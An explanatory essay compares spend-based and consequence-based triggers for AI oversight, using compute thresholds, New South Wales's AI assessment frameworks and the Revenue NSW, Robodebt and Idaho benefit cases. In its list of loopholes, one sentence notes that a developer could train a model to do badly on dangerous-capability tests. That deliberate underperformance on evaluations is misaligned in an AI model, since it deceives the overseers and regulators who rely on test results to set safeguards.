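# Should AI oversight scale with money spent or with potential consequences?

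## How oversight is triggered, and why cost and harm can differ

Oversight of an AI system is scrutiny by someone other than the team that builds or uses it. It may be a review before launch, outside testing, a duty to report to a regulator, or a licence. Governments use AI to book meeting rooms and to work out who owes them money, and developers build everything from student projects to models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. No government has the staff to examine all of these systems, and most do not need examining. Oversight therefore needs a trigger, which is a condition that determines which systems get a closer look.

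People disagree about what should trigger oversight. Some rules depend on money or size, such as a project's budget, a company's revenue, or the computing power used to build a model. Others depend on what could go wrong, for whom, and how badly. Money is easier to use because it is already expressed as a number, but a system's cost can be a poor guide to the harm it can do.

### What a trigger does

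Most triggers are thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert group advising Governor Gavin Newsom, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that puts whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity under more scrutiny. American law has many of them. A business with less than $500,000 in annual revenue can be exempt from the record-keeping duties of the Fair Labor Standards Act, and a bank with $250 billion or more in assets gets heightened attention from the Federal Reserve. Both thresholds measure size, but the first is meant to spare small firms paperwork. Only the bank threshold treats size as a sign of danger, because a large bank's failure would hurt everyone else.

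For AI, the group says a threshold could measure the developer, the cost of building the model, the model itself, or its impact. Developer size and building cost both measure resources, so a trigger based on either is spend-based. The Australian state of New South Wales, for example, has used a budget threshold of A$5 million for AI projects.

A consequence-based trigger depends on the harm a system could do to people, judged from its use, the number of people it affects, and how severe and reversible the harm would be. The AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, uses this kind of trigger when it places extra duties on AI for hiring or education, regardless of what the software cost.

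A capability trigger depends on what a model can do, regardless of its price or where people use it. Leading developers apply such triggers to themselves. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites as examples the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which each tie stronger security and deployment controls to defined levels of capability.

Nearly every trigger relies on a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure. A budget can stand in for risk because every project has a budget, while nobody can determine the risk from a project plan. When budget and risk don't match, the trigger can leave out a harmful system (a missed case) or include a harmless one (a false alarm). Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed cases, and lowering it does the reverse, so reducing both requires a better proxy.

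### When a review is worth making

A review costs money and delays things, so it has to earn its keep. A simple test says that it does when

(share of the harm it would prevent) × (expected harm) > cost of the review

where expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up. The price of the system does not appear anywhere in the test.

Two hypothetical systems show how cost and harm can differ. One agency pays A$8 million for a tool that books its meeting rooms and vehicles. The tool affects nobody's rights, and a failure delays people by ten minutes. Another agency pays A$200,000 for a tool that matches tax records against benefit payments and sends out debt notices. It covers 400,000 people and gets 1% of them wrong, so 4,000 people lose A$2,000 each. The total harm is A$8 million, 40 times the price of the tool.

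Now draw a line at A$5 million. It catches the scheduling tool, a false alarm, and lets the debt tool through, a missed case.

Suppose a proper review costs A$200,000 and would prevent half of the harm. For the debt tool, it would save A$4 million, twenty times its cost. The review easily passes the test, but an official who thinks in budgets will balk at it because it doubles the price of the project. For the scheduling tool, the same review would prevent almost no harm.

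The price of software and the harm it does can differ because the price mostly covers building it, while the harm grows with every person it affects. Running the software on one more person costs almost nothing, and the people affected are usually not the ones paying for it.

The A$5 million threshold is still a sensible guard against waste, and A$8 million is a lot of public money to spend on a scheduling tool that never works. If wasted money counts as harm, the tool may deserve a review. But it would be a different kind of review, because an auditor checking whether the software will arrive on time has no particular reason to ask whether the debts are real.

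The government could lower the budget threshold to A$200,000, which would catch the debt tool. But suppose 300 other projects fall between the old threshold and the new one. Reviewing them would cost another A$60 million. If catching a tool as harmful as the debt tool saves A$4 million, the extra reviews break even only if 15 of the 300 projects, or one in twenty, are equally harmful. It would be much cheaper to ask every project team at the start how many people the project affects and what it can take away from them.

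The example stipulated an error rate of 1%. A real agency would have to guess the rate in advance, but the guess can be very rough. If a review costs A$200,000 and prevents half of the harm, it breaks even at A$400,000 of expected harm, which is 200 wrong notices among 400,000 people. The review therefore pays for itself if the tool errs more than once in 2,000 cases, so an official who is unsure whether the true rate is 0.5% or 3% can still reach the right decision. A rough guess is not enough where the harm is rare and enormous, as people fear from the most capable AI models, because estimates of the probability may differ by factors of a thousand.

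### Training compute and what it costs

For those models, regulators have mostly relied on a different measure of resources, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and is easy to confuse with chip speed, which is measured in operations per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled. A slow chip can perform many operations if it runs for long enough.

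Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9×10^20 in a week. Regulatory thresholds are far higher. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations (FLOP). President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump later revoked, required reports to the government above 10^26 FLOP, a figure that California has since used in its own law. A single A100 running at full speed would need about 10,000 years to reach 10^26.

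Turning 10^26 FLOP into money takes three steps, and each involves an assumption.

The H100, a later Nvidia chip and still the usual yardstick for rental prices, has a theoretical peak of close to 10^15 operations a second. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so this estimate assumes 4×10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours, which is equivalent to 50,000 chips running for about two months. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs roughly $140 million. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs a tenth as much, about $14 million.

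Two dollars was a fair price for early 2026 and is now low. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a one-year H100 contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put an index of actual transactions at the price in its title, against a median advertised rate of $3.53. Here is what those prices do to the same two training runs, at 4×10^14 useful operations a second:

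| Price basis | Per chip-hour | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70 | $12 million | $118 million |
| One-year contract, March 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 | $16 million | $163 million |
| Transaction index, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $2.74 | $19 million | $190 million |
| Median advertised rate, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $3.53 | $25 million | $245 million |

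The transaction figure is probably the best current guide, since most rental volume goes through negotiated contracts of six months or more, and few large buyers pay the advertised rate. Demand outran supply, so H100 rents did not drop as observers had expected when Nvidia's Blackwell generation arrived with its lower cost per operation. SemiAnalysis reports that H100s are still the best value for some training work.

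Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 FLOP would cost only $70 million, at $1.80 per chip-hour. That implies about 7×10^14 useful operations per second per chip, well above what large clusters usually achieve. Estimates for the same training run therefore range from $70 million to $245 million, depending on assumptions unrelated to what the model can do. None of these figures includes salaries or experiments before the final run.

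Changes in the price of compute are a good reason to write a rule in operations rather than dollars. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, included a training-cost threshold of $100 million. At October 2025 prices, that sum would have bought about 8.5×10^25 FLOP on H100s. A year later, it would have bought about 5.3×10^25. The comparison is rough because the two prices come from different indices, but the amount of compute needed to reach the threshold would have fallen by roughly a third with no change to the law. The largest developers also own chips or secure them for four or five years at undisclosed prices, so outsiders can only guess at their real costs.

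AI prices need not move together. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that chip rents rose during 2026 while the price of tokens, the fragments of text by which developers bill customers, fell. A government agency that pays by the token could therefore buy the same work for less while the developer's training bill went up. The agency's contract could then fall below an oversight threshold based on contract value, and the developer's training run could cross one based on training cost, without any change in risk.

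### Five qualities of a trigger

Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a trigger for oversight on six grounds, and the California group weighs thresholds on three practical ones. Most of these grounds concern five qualities: how accurately a trigger tracks harm, how early it can be applied, how much it costs to measure, how easily people can game it, and who measures it. Heim and Koessler's sixth ground is that compute rises with a developer's wealth, so a compute threshold spares small firms. This matters for deciding who can bear the burden of regulation, but it is not evidence of danger.

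Compute gives some indication of a model's risk. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its loss, which is the error in its predictions. Lower loss tends to bring more capability, and a more capable model can do more damage when someone misuses it or when it fails. But Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, still call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" because the links from compute to loss, from loss to capability, and from capability to harm are all imperfect. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how well society copes when they do, and how widely the model spreads once it is finished, none of which compute measures.

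A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as models grow. In July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 FLOP, so the American threshold was above every model then known. But the compute used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year, a rate that multiplies it by ten in about twenty months. A threshold meant for the next generation of models can soon cover the ordinary products of several companies.

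The main advantage of spending thresholds is timing, because a developer estimates its compute before training begins, if only to plan the budget. It can test capabilities only once there is a model to test, and it learns the effect on the public after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that a regulator can hardly require care over training data if the developer learns only after deployment that the rule applies. This is a strong objection to consequence-based triggers for general-purpose models, whose developers may not know how customers will use them. The objection is much weaker for a tool built for one job, such as debt matching, because the agency that orders it knows from the start whose records it will search.

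Spending is also easy to measure. A project's budget already exists, and anyone with a model's specifications can calculate its training compute in an afternoon, although there is no agreed standard for what to include. Testing capabilities takes more effort, because small changes in the wording of a question can change the result, and it is very hard to prove that a model lacks an ability that testers failed to bring out. Risk is even harder to estimate because a new technology has little history to learn from. The effort needed to measure consequences depends on how much detail the rule requires. It is easy to count the people a system affects but harder to agree on how badly a wrong decision hurts them.

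Researchers disagree about whether developers can game a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler (2024) call it difficult because a developer who cuts compute also gets a weaker model. But *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques, taken from Pistillo and Villalobos, for reaching frontier capability below the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an already trained model, and using far more compute when the model answers questions. The thresholds do not count compute used to answer questions. Heim and Koessler's argument holds for a fixed training method, but methods have changed.

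Other triggers have their own loopholes. An agency can split an A$6 million project into two of A$3 million. A developer can pick the tests that suit it, or train a model to do badly on tests for dangerous capabilities. Someone filling in a risk questionnaire may be tempted to describe a system that makes decisions as one that only offers advice.

Critics of budget-based oversight tend to overlook one of its advantages, that a finance department already checks the figure for its own reasons. Compute could be checked independently too, since the companies that rent out chips can see how much a customer uses without seeing the model. So far, this isn't happening. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that all three jurisdictions it examines rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

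Consequence-based rules often depend on organisations to rate the risk of the systems they want to build or use. The California group cites a New York AI law as a warning, because companies decided for themselves whether it applied to them. The result was widespread "null compliance". Few companies published what the law required, and outsiders could not tell whether a company that published nothing was breaking the law or had judged itself exempt.

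Most defenders of compute thresholds want them to serve only as a first filter. Heim and Koessler sensibly propose that cruder proxies should trigger lighter and less final duties. A developer that crosses a compute threshold might have to notify the government and test its model, and the test results would then determine what safeguards it needs. The burden of such a filter is small because, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out, only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

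However, the second stage can correct only the first filter's false alarms, not the cases it misses. If the filter flags the scheduling tool, a reviewer examines it, finds nothing wrong and clears it. The debt tool falls below the A$5 million threshold, so it never reaches a reviewer unless another rule brings it in. Without such a rule, no outsider will examine the tool until someone is billed for money they do not owe.

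## New South Wales and its A$5 million line for AI projects

The hypothetical debt tool had a real counterpart in New South Wales (NSW). Revenue NSW, the agency that collects the state's taxes and fines, can recover an unpaid fine with a garnishee order, which requires a bank to hand over money from the debtor's account. The debtor gets no specific notice before the bank takes the money. Staff once issued these orders by hand, but from the beginning of 2016, software selected the debtors and sent the orders to the four largest banks overnight, without an official deciding on any of them.

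The state's Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government agencies, exposed this system. Shortly afterwards, the government announced a framework for reviewing AI projects, with a threshold of A$5 million. It has since rewritten the framework twice.

### Revenue NSW's automated orders

Revenue NSW issued 6,905 garnishee orders in 2010–11 and more than 1.6 million in 2018–19, according to the NSW Ombudsman's *Annexure A* (2021). The 1.6 million orders concerned about 237,500 people, because the software tried one bank after another until it found an account. If the debt was larger than the balance, the bank generally handed over the whole balance. Some people who complained had no income other than welfare payments.

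Many found out when they could not pay for their groceries or buy a ticket home. *Revenue NSW* (2024), the NSW Ombudsman's report on a later investigation, lists 38 complaints about garnishee orders in 2011–12 and 220 in 2014–15. Much of the rise therefore came before full automation, when Revenue NSW had only started sending its orders electronically.

Many of these people did owe the money, whereas Robodebt, a federal scheme, billed welfare recipients for debts they often did not owe. An error rate like the one in the hypothetical example would therefore not have captured most of the problem, because the software could find the right person, debt and bank and still leave a family with no money for food.

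The most effective remedy was a simple rule that banks leave a minimum amount in each account. Revenue NSW began telling them to do so in August 2016, starting at A$447.70, and requests for refunds fell from 1,963 in 2015–16 to 870 the year after. State law already protected a minimum when courts took money from someone's wages, so a competent reviewer could have thought of doing the same for bank accounts before the first mass orders went out. The Ombudsman had suggested it by mid-2014.

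The legal problem took longer to settle. The law gave the decision to an official, but no official was making it, so the NSW Ombudsman found that the system was contrary to law from January 2016 to March 2019. After that, a staff member approved each day's orders in bulk, using a report that showed a green or red light for each rule. On one day in March 2020, the list contained 7,386 people. The Ombudsman also found this arrangement "wrong", because it did not give the official a clear and complete basis for the decision.

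No cost for the system appears to have been published. There may never have been a single figure, because Revenue NSW's own analysts and coders created the central software in 2013 and kept adding to it. The system was dangerous partly because the orders were very cheap to send, which is also one reason the agency programmed the software to prioritise them. In 2019–20 Revenue NSW attempted about 1.07 million bank orders and fewer than 13,000 property seizures, which require a visit in person.

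### The framework of 2022

The government announced its AI Assurance Framework a few weeks after the Ombudsman's 2021 report, and agencies had to use it from March 2022. As iTnews' *NSW gov AI projects to face new risk regime* explains, every agency had to work through a set of questions about its AI project. It then had to send the answers to a new expert body, now called the AI Review Committee, if any one of three conditions applied:

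- The project cost more than A$5 million.
- Its money came from the Digital Restart Fund, a A$2.1 billion pool for government technology.
- The agency found a risk that was still "midrange or higher" after its planned safeguards.

The design was good in principle. The two spending conditions would cover big projects whatever the agency thought of them, and the risk condition would cover cheap projects that could hurt people.

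However, the agency itself judged whether its project met the risk condition. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *NSW Government Artificial Intelligence Assurance Framework*, a "Responsible Officer" in the agency considered the most significant risks, counted how many were medium, high or very high, and chose the level of control to match. Only the risk left after safeguards mattered, so an officer who was confident enough in the safeguards could keep a project from going to the committee.

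The committee's advice was not binding either. An agency could reject a recommendation as long as it wrote down its reasons. Agencies could also skip the whole process for widely available commercial software that they had not customised.

### "Why is that the parameter?"

NSW Parliament's *Report on Proceedings Before Portfolio Committee No. 1* (2024) records that the committee questioned the officials in charge on 11 March 2024. By then the government was planning to merge its AI reviews into its general checks on technology projects, which also started at A$5 million. The chair, Jeremy Buckingham, asked why the threshold was A$5 million.

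Laura Christie, the head of Digital NSW, the state's central technology office, answered that A$5 million was already the threshold for the "gateway process for ICT investment", which her team ran for Treasury. She called it "kind of the appropriate level" at which to start scrutinising a project. She did not mention what AI might do to people. The state had chosen the threshold for IT projects in general and was now going to use it for AI.

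Using an existing gateway made sense because it already had staff and a register of projects, and agencies had to pass through it to get large sums of money. Questions about AI would therefore reach people who could still influence the decision to invest. Jessica Ho, who ran the gateway's reviews, later told Digital NSW that the merger let the government consider whether an AI solution was suitable "before we start to build and invest". A rule based on harm lacks that leverage unless someone ties it to a decision that the agency needs.

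Abigail Boyd, another member of the committee, was more interested in who did the rating. She recalled that agencies had also assessed their own cybersecurity, and that the Auditor-General had not found the results very robust. She also said that NSW Police had admitted to using facial recognition technology without testing it for bias, and asked whether they had "ticked it off themselves". Christie could not speak about that example, and her department later suggested asking the police. Christie said the ratings were not subjective because agencies followed an objective framework, but she agreed that the agencies did the rating themselves.

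Christie defended self-assessment by arguing that AI had become too common for any other approach. Reviewing every use centrally, Christie said, would create "a considerable bottleneck", and agencies would learn less about managing the technology themselves.

The numbers support her point about the bottleneck. The state's auditors found 357 AI tools in 21 of the 26 largest agencies in 2025, although iTnews' *NSW auditor* notes that some were still pilots. Brookes reports in *NSW govt to refresh AI framework* that the AI Review Committee passed a dozen assessments in its first year. At that pace, it would take about 30 years to review 357 tools.

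But this argument supports any other filter as much as one based on budget. Every agency already had to answer questions about risk. The government could have used those answers to pick the dozen most worrying projects, which would have given the committee no more work than picking the dozen most expensive.

The best argument for keeping the budget line is that agencies were rating themselves. An agency that is too optimistic about its safeguards can rate a high risk as low, but that optimism does not bring an A$8 million project under the A$5 million line, although splitting the project might. The line therefore gives some protection against optimistic ratings, but only for expensive projects. To get the same protection for cheaper ones, the state could check a random sample of low ratings, which would not create much of a bottleneck. Christie did not want her office to do this kind of work.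 She said she would rather it helped agencies with their homework than "mark the homework", and left the checking to each agency's audit committee and the Auditor-General.

All twelve projects in the committee's first year needed changes before they could pass. One was a facial matching system that Service NSW, the agency through which people access state government services, used to speed up background checks on people who work with children. At the hearing, Ho said the problems the committee had found included poor data, weak security, compliance with legislation, and no other way to get the service if the AI failed.

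The committee asked for changes to all twelve projects, which suggests that reviewing them was worthwhile, unless it would ask for changes to any project. The result doesn't show whether value or risk is the better trigger for review, because Brookes describes the projects as "high-value or high-risk", and the two groups may have had different problems.

A month after the hearing, the Department of Customer Service, which includes Digital NSW, corrected the record in a letter that NSW Parliament published. The department wrote that the framework also applied to projects below A$5 million and to systems already in operation, and that agencies "must" submit their assessments to the committee if the remaining risk was mid-range or higher. A project's cost had therefore never been the only ground for review. At the hearing, Christie's colleague Daniel Roelink had said only that such agencies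 were "recommended" to submit their assessments.

### The version of 2024

The second version, renamed the AI Assessment Framework, came out later in 2024 and added to the confusion. The NSW Government announced in its press release that the committee would consider AI projects that cost more than A$5 million "and" were higher risk. If both conditions had to hold, a cheap but dangerous project would never reach the committee, and this would have been the worst rule for a system like Revenue NSW's.

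Other official descriptions differed. Digital NSW wrote that the central checks applied to all digital projects over A$5 million and "potentially" to smaller ones with high risk. *NSW Digital Journey*, a set of Digital NSW slides (Bateman, 2025), gave the clearest instructions. An agency had to submit any project or system whose remaining risk was high or very high, whatever it cost. The budget affected only how the agency submitted it. Projects above A$5 million went through the general technology checks, while for smaller ones the agency emailed the committee's secretariat.

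The slides are probably the better guide to the rule, because they were instructions to agencies and because a page from the federal government's Australian Government Architecture also describes referral based on remaining risk. But an official with a A$200,000 project who read only the press release would reasonably have concluded that the committee did not need to review it.

According to the slides, the new version no longer required expensive projects with little risk to go to the committee, which removed unnecessary referrals like that of the A$8 million scheduling tool. The agency still rated the risk, but the level that required a referral rose from mid-range to high. A cheap project with a mid-range risk therefore no longer had to go to the committee, as it had in 2022.

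Digital NSW also classed any solution using generative AI, which produces text or images, as higher risk. This rule was easy to apply and hard to dispute, but it was based on the technology used rather than the potential consequences. It covered a generative AI tool that drafts meeting minutes but not older software that takes money from bank accounts.

### The redesign of 2026

The third version appeared in early February 2026, and GovTech Review covered it on 6 February in *NSW announces framework to strengthen AI oversight*. The NSW Government said in *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* that it was replacing "lengthy, subjective self-assessments", although Christie had told Boyd two years earlier that the self-assessments were not subjective.

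An agency now assesses an AI system by filling in a spreadsheet. According to Apolitical's *New South Wales AI Assessment Framework*, the agency answers 16 questions about the system, and fixed rules turn the answers into a risk level and a list of compulsory steps, such as a privacy or human rights assessment. If the risk is high or critical, the agency must refer the system to the committee. It must repeat the assessment whenever the system's purpose, data or features change. The government says an assessment that used to take days now takes less than half an hour. Canada scores automated decisions in a broadly similar way.

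The government gives the example of a public chatbot that helps people apply for services. The chatbot counts as high risk because it could collect sensitive personal information and influence the advice people get, so it goes to the committee regardless of its cost.

Asking officials for facts instead of risk ratings is an improvement because it leaves them less room for optimism. Whether a system handles sensitive information is less open to judgment than whether its privacy risk is "medium". But the agency still supplies the facts. If it gets one wrong and the result is low, the system does not go to the committee, and the mistake may never be discovered.

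The A$5 million line is still used, but in a smaller role. Projects above it, and those with money from the Digital Restart Fund, get extra central checks, including on whether the agency has followed the AI rules. This is a good use of the line's independence, because someone outside the agency now reviews how it assessed its most expensive projects. The committee has also become somewhat more independent. InnovationAus' *NSW government sets up centralised AI office* reports that it got its first independent chair, former Human Rights Commissioner Edward Santow, in 2025. The committee's advice is still not binding, according to Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee*.

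Budgets may also be getting harder to use as a trigger for oversight. The Audit Office of NSW's *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026) examined ten agencies that use AI heavily or could, and found that most did not centrally track what they spent on it. IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run* adds that suppliers are moving from fixed per-user prices to usage-based charges. An agency that pays this way may not know until the end of the year whether it has crossed a spending threshold.

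Risk-based rules have a similar weakness. All ten agencies kept a register of their AI, but four registers covered only uses the agency had assessed under the framework, so any tool that nobody thought to assess would be left out.

### What each version would have caught

Revenue NSW automated its orders in January 2016, before any of these rules existed. The table shows what would probably have happened if the rules had applied, and compares the order system with the hypothetical scheduling tool.

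| Rule | What sends a project to the committee | Scheduling tool, A$8 million | Revenue NSW's orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget line alone | Cost above A$5 million | Yes | Probably not |
| 2022 | Cost, Digital Restart Fund money, or a self-rated risk of mid-range or higher | Yes | Only if Revenue NSW saw it as AI and rated it mid-range or higher |
| 2024, press release | Cost above A$5 million and higher risk | No | Probably not |
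| 2024, slides | Self-rated risk of high or very high | No | Only if Revenue NSW rated it high |
| 2026 | High or critical risk under fixed rules | No | Probably yes, if Revenue NSW answered accurately |

The last "probably" is based on the chatbot example. If a chatbot that helps people apply for a service is high risk, a system that takes money from their accounts should be too.

The 2022 entry includes a condition about AI because Revenue NSW and the Ombudsman agreed that the software behind the orders used no machine learning or other AI. It followed rules that people had written. The agency added AI only in September 2018, when it introduced a model that predicts which debtors are vulnerable so that the software can exclude them. In *Statement from Revenue CEO Scott Johnston*, Johnston argued on this ground that AI had protected customers and had not emptied their accounts. He had a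 point, and it reveals a problem with any rule that covers only AI, since such a rule could have sent the protective model for review and ignored the software doing the damage. Bello y Villarino and co-authors, who tested two regulatory frameworks against a large set of public-sector systems, likewise conclude that laws against this kind of harm should not be limited to AI. Digital NSW's 2025 slides define AI to include automation, which closes the gap if agencies read the definition that way.

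A referral might not have been enough. In December 2018 the Ombudsman formally advised Revenue NSW to get outside legal advice on whether it could automate the orders. When the Ombudsman's staff later found that the agency had not done so, they commissioned an opinion themselves. Revenue NSW did adopt most of the Ombudsman's other suggestions, and complaints fell from 214 in 2015–16 to 40 in 2018–19. This suggests that non-binding advice can work, but that it works slowly, and least well when following it might require the agency to stop what it is doing.

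All three versions are also weak on systems that are already running. The department told parliament in April 2024 that the framework applied to these systems. Yet the Audit Office of NSW's *Revenue NSW’s administration of hardship assistance* found in October 2025 that Revenue NSW had still not reassessed its tools for fines and debts against the framework, and was not required to. The overall accuracy of its model for identifying vulnerable people had dropped from 97% in July 2021 to 83% in April 2025. Revenue NSW had never set a target, so there was no way to tell whether 83% was acceptable. iTnews understands, in *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*, that the redesign also does not require agencies to reassess an existing system unless it has changed substantially. The auditors have since recommended that agencies assess all AI the framework covers by the end of June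 2027.

The state's 2024–25 budget gave Revenue NSW A$28 million over four years to modernise its technology, more than five times the A$5 million threshold. If the upgrade includes the software behind the orders, its cost may bring that software before a central reviewer, roughly ten years after the software began emptying accounts.

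## Benefit systems in Australia, Idaho and Michigan

Many of the people Revenue NSW pursued did owe the money. Three other governments, relying on software, cut or demanded back benefits that people were entitled to. The systems differed greatly in size. Idaho set disabled people's support with a spreadsheet, while Michigan bought a $47 million system for its unemployment insurance. Australia's Robodebt began as an in-house software project and eventually cost the federal government almost A$1 billion.

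### Robodebt

Centrelink, Australia's welfare agency, pays benefits every fortnight, and the amount depends on what the recipient earned in that fortnight, but the tax office holds income figures for whole years. Parliament of Australia's *Case Studies* explains that the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had compared the two sets of records for about 20 years. Its staff investigated the differences by hand and could get through only some of them.

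Robodebt automated this work from about July 2015 to November 2019. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the scheme spread a person's income evenly over a period and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why. Anyone who couldn't explain the difference, or who didn't reply, got a debt.

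Averaging goes wrong when income is uneven. Take a hypothetical benefit of A$550 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar the recipient earns above A$150. A farm worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or 13 fortnights, and claims nothing. For the other 13 fortnights she has no work, reports no income and correctly receives the full A$550. Her tax record shows only the yearly total of A$26,000. Averaging then gives:

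- Income per fortnight: A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000
- Reduction in benefit: (A$1,000 − A$150) × 0.5 = A$425
- Apparent debt: A$425 × 13 = A$5,525

She owes nothing. Her tax record and her reports were correct, but the calculation moved half of her wages into months when she had none. According to iTnews' *DHS hired Data61 three times to help fix its robo-debt program*, seasonal workers often complained about this. To clear herself, the worker would need payslips showing when she earned the money, and the scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 financial year. The main public service union told Parliament that the department had also stopped checking the figures with employers before it raised a debt.

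The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, roughly A$4,100 each, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, roughly A$2,000 each. Some of these people owed money, and the settlement has a separate category for those whose recalculated debt was at least as large as what they had repaid. But the law required the department to use people's actual fortnightly income, so averaging alone could not establish a debt. The Federal Court also refers to many documented deaths connected with the scheme's debts.

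Nobody appears to have published what the software cost to build. Department staff built the online system in 2015–16 and tried it on 1,000 people in July 2016 before extending it. The averaging is a division that anyone can do on a phone. In the transcript of *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese reads out the Royal Commission's estimates that the government spent A$971 million on setting up, running, suspending and unwinding Robodebt, and saved A$406 million, for a net loss of A$565 million.

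Robodebt is therefore a poor example of a cheap project that fell below a budget threshold. A threshold based on the cost of the software might have missed it, but one based on the cost of the whole programme would easily have covered it. The scheme passed the government's most senior financial check when Cabinet approved it in the 2015–16 budget, as part of a package that ministers expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

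Cabinet did not hear about the legal problem. In late 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had warned that averaging might not be lawful. A memo to ministers in February 2015 mentioned that the plan would need new legislation. By 3 March, the budget proposal stated that no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the way of assessing income would not change.

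Tribunals later rejected averaging in many individual cases, but the department kept using it. The government did not drop averaging as the sole basis for a debt until November 2019, after Victoria Legal Aid had gone to court. A class action began the same month, and the government settled it in 2021 for about A$112 million.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, then uncovered thousands of documents about what officials had known. Two members of the class action used them to challenge the settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland called this the largest class action settlement in Australian history. The Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. With legal and administrative costs, it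 could reach A$548.5 million. Added to the Royal Commission's estimate, that could bring the net loss to more than A$1.1 billion.

### Idaho's budget formula

Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities, lets states pay for disabled people to live at home instead of in an institution. In Idaho, about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities took part, each with a yearly budget that limited how much support they could buy. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) says the state calculated these budgets with a program running a spreadsheet of needs and dollar amounts.

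An assessor visited the person, ticked boxes on a six-page form and typed the answers into a computer. The tool started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. A person who needed "total support" using the toilet got more than one who needed "assistance". One woman's budget for 2011–12 started at $24,476.75. The tool subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which brought the total to $30,167.94 before adjustments for her other needs.

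According to Midpage's summary of a later appeal ruling, Idaho changed the tool's starting sum, variables and weights in July 2011, and many budgets fell. Some fell by as much as 42%, according to the plaintiffs' complaint, which Courthouse News quoted. The state's letters gave the new amount but not the reason for it. When people asked for the formula, the state refused to release it, saying it contained "trade secrets", according to *K.W. v. Armstrong* by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho. The ACLU represented the plaintiffs. The court restored the old budgets while the case continued.

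Before Judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled on Idaho's formula in March 2016, the state's own analyst testified about how the state had built it. The state started with 3,512 records of past participants and threw out about 1,300 that were plainly wrong. Hundreds more had incomplete payment totals or identity numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems. One record showed a yearly budget of $24 million. The state loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733, and nobody found out at the time why it had rejected the rest.

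The court put the loss at 66% of the sample, which seems to leave out the first 1,300 records lost. Including those, the state lost 79%. The state argued that the remaining 733 records were still enough to be statistically significant. But a large enough sample protects only against chance error, not against the bias that arises when the missing records belong to a particular kind of person, and one region of the state was substantially underrepresented. The court also reasoned that so many known errors suggested there were others nobody had found.

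The state's own staff estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of participants too little, which is 360 to 540 people. When employees reconsidered budgets by hand, they raised 62% of them. People with adequate budgets had little reason to ask for reconsideration, so this figure isn't an error rate for the whole programme, but it should have prompted the state to check the formula. Instead, the state abolished the reconsideration step. It never checked how many people had too little, although a manager testified that it had planned regular tests and stopped on legal advice during the lawsuit.

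That left formal appeals, which were hard to use. An official could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it, and the state had never defined that phrase. If the official refused, the person got no reasons. People could not use the booklet containing their assessment as evidence, because its publisher wanted to keep the contents confidential. Almost 39% had no legal guardian or conservator. When a lawyer asked how the state made sure that someone without family or an advocate could appeal, the manager said she was not aware that it did anything.

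The court held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of benefits, violating their constitutional right to due process. It ordered the state to plan how to improve the tool and test it regularly, and to ensure that everyone who appealed had a suitable helper. It also rejected the state's third attempt at a letter explaining the cuts. The eventual settlement required the state to put its health and safety standard in writing and let people copy their assessments, according to National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. Secrecy became a problem again when Idaho considered a replacement assessment whose publisher did not let Medicaid recipients see its manual. The ACLU of Idaho reports that a judge ruled in 2023 that this too would violate due process.

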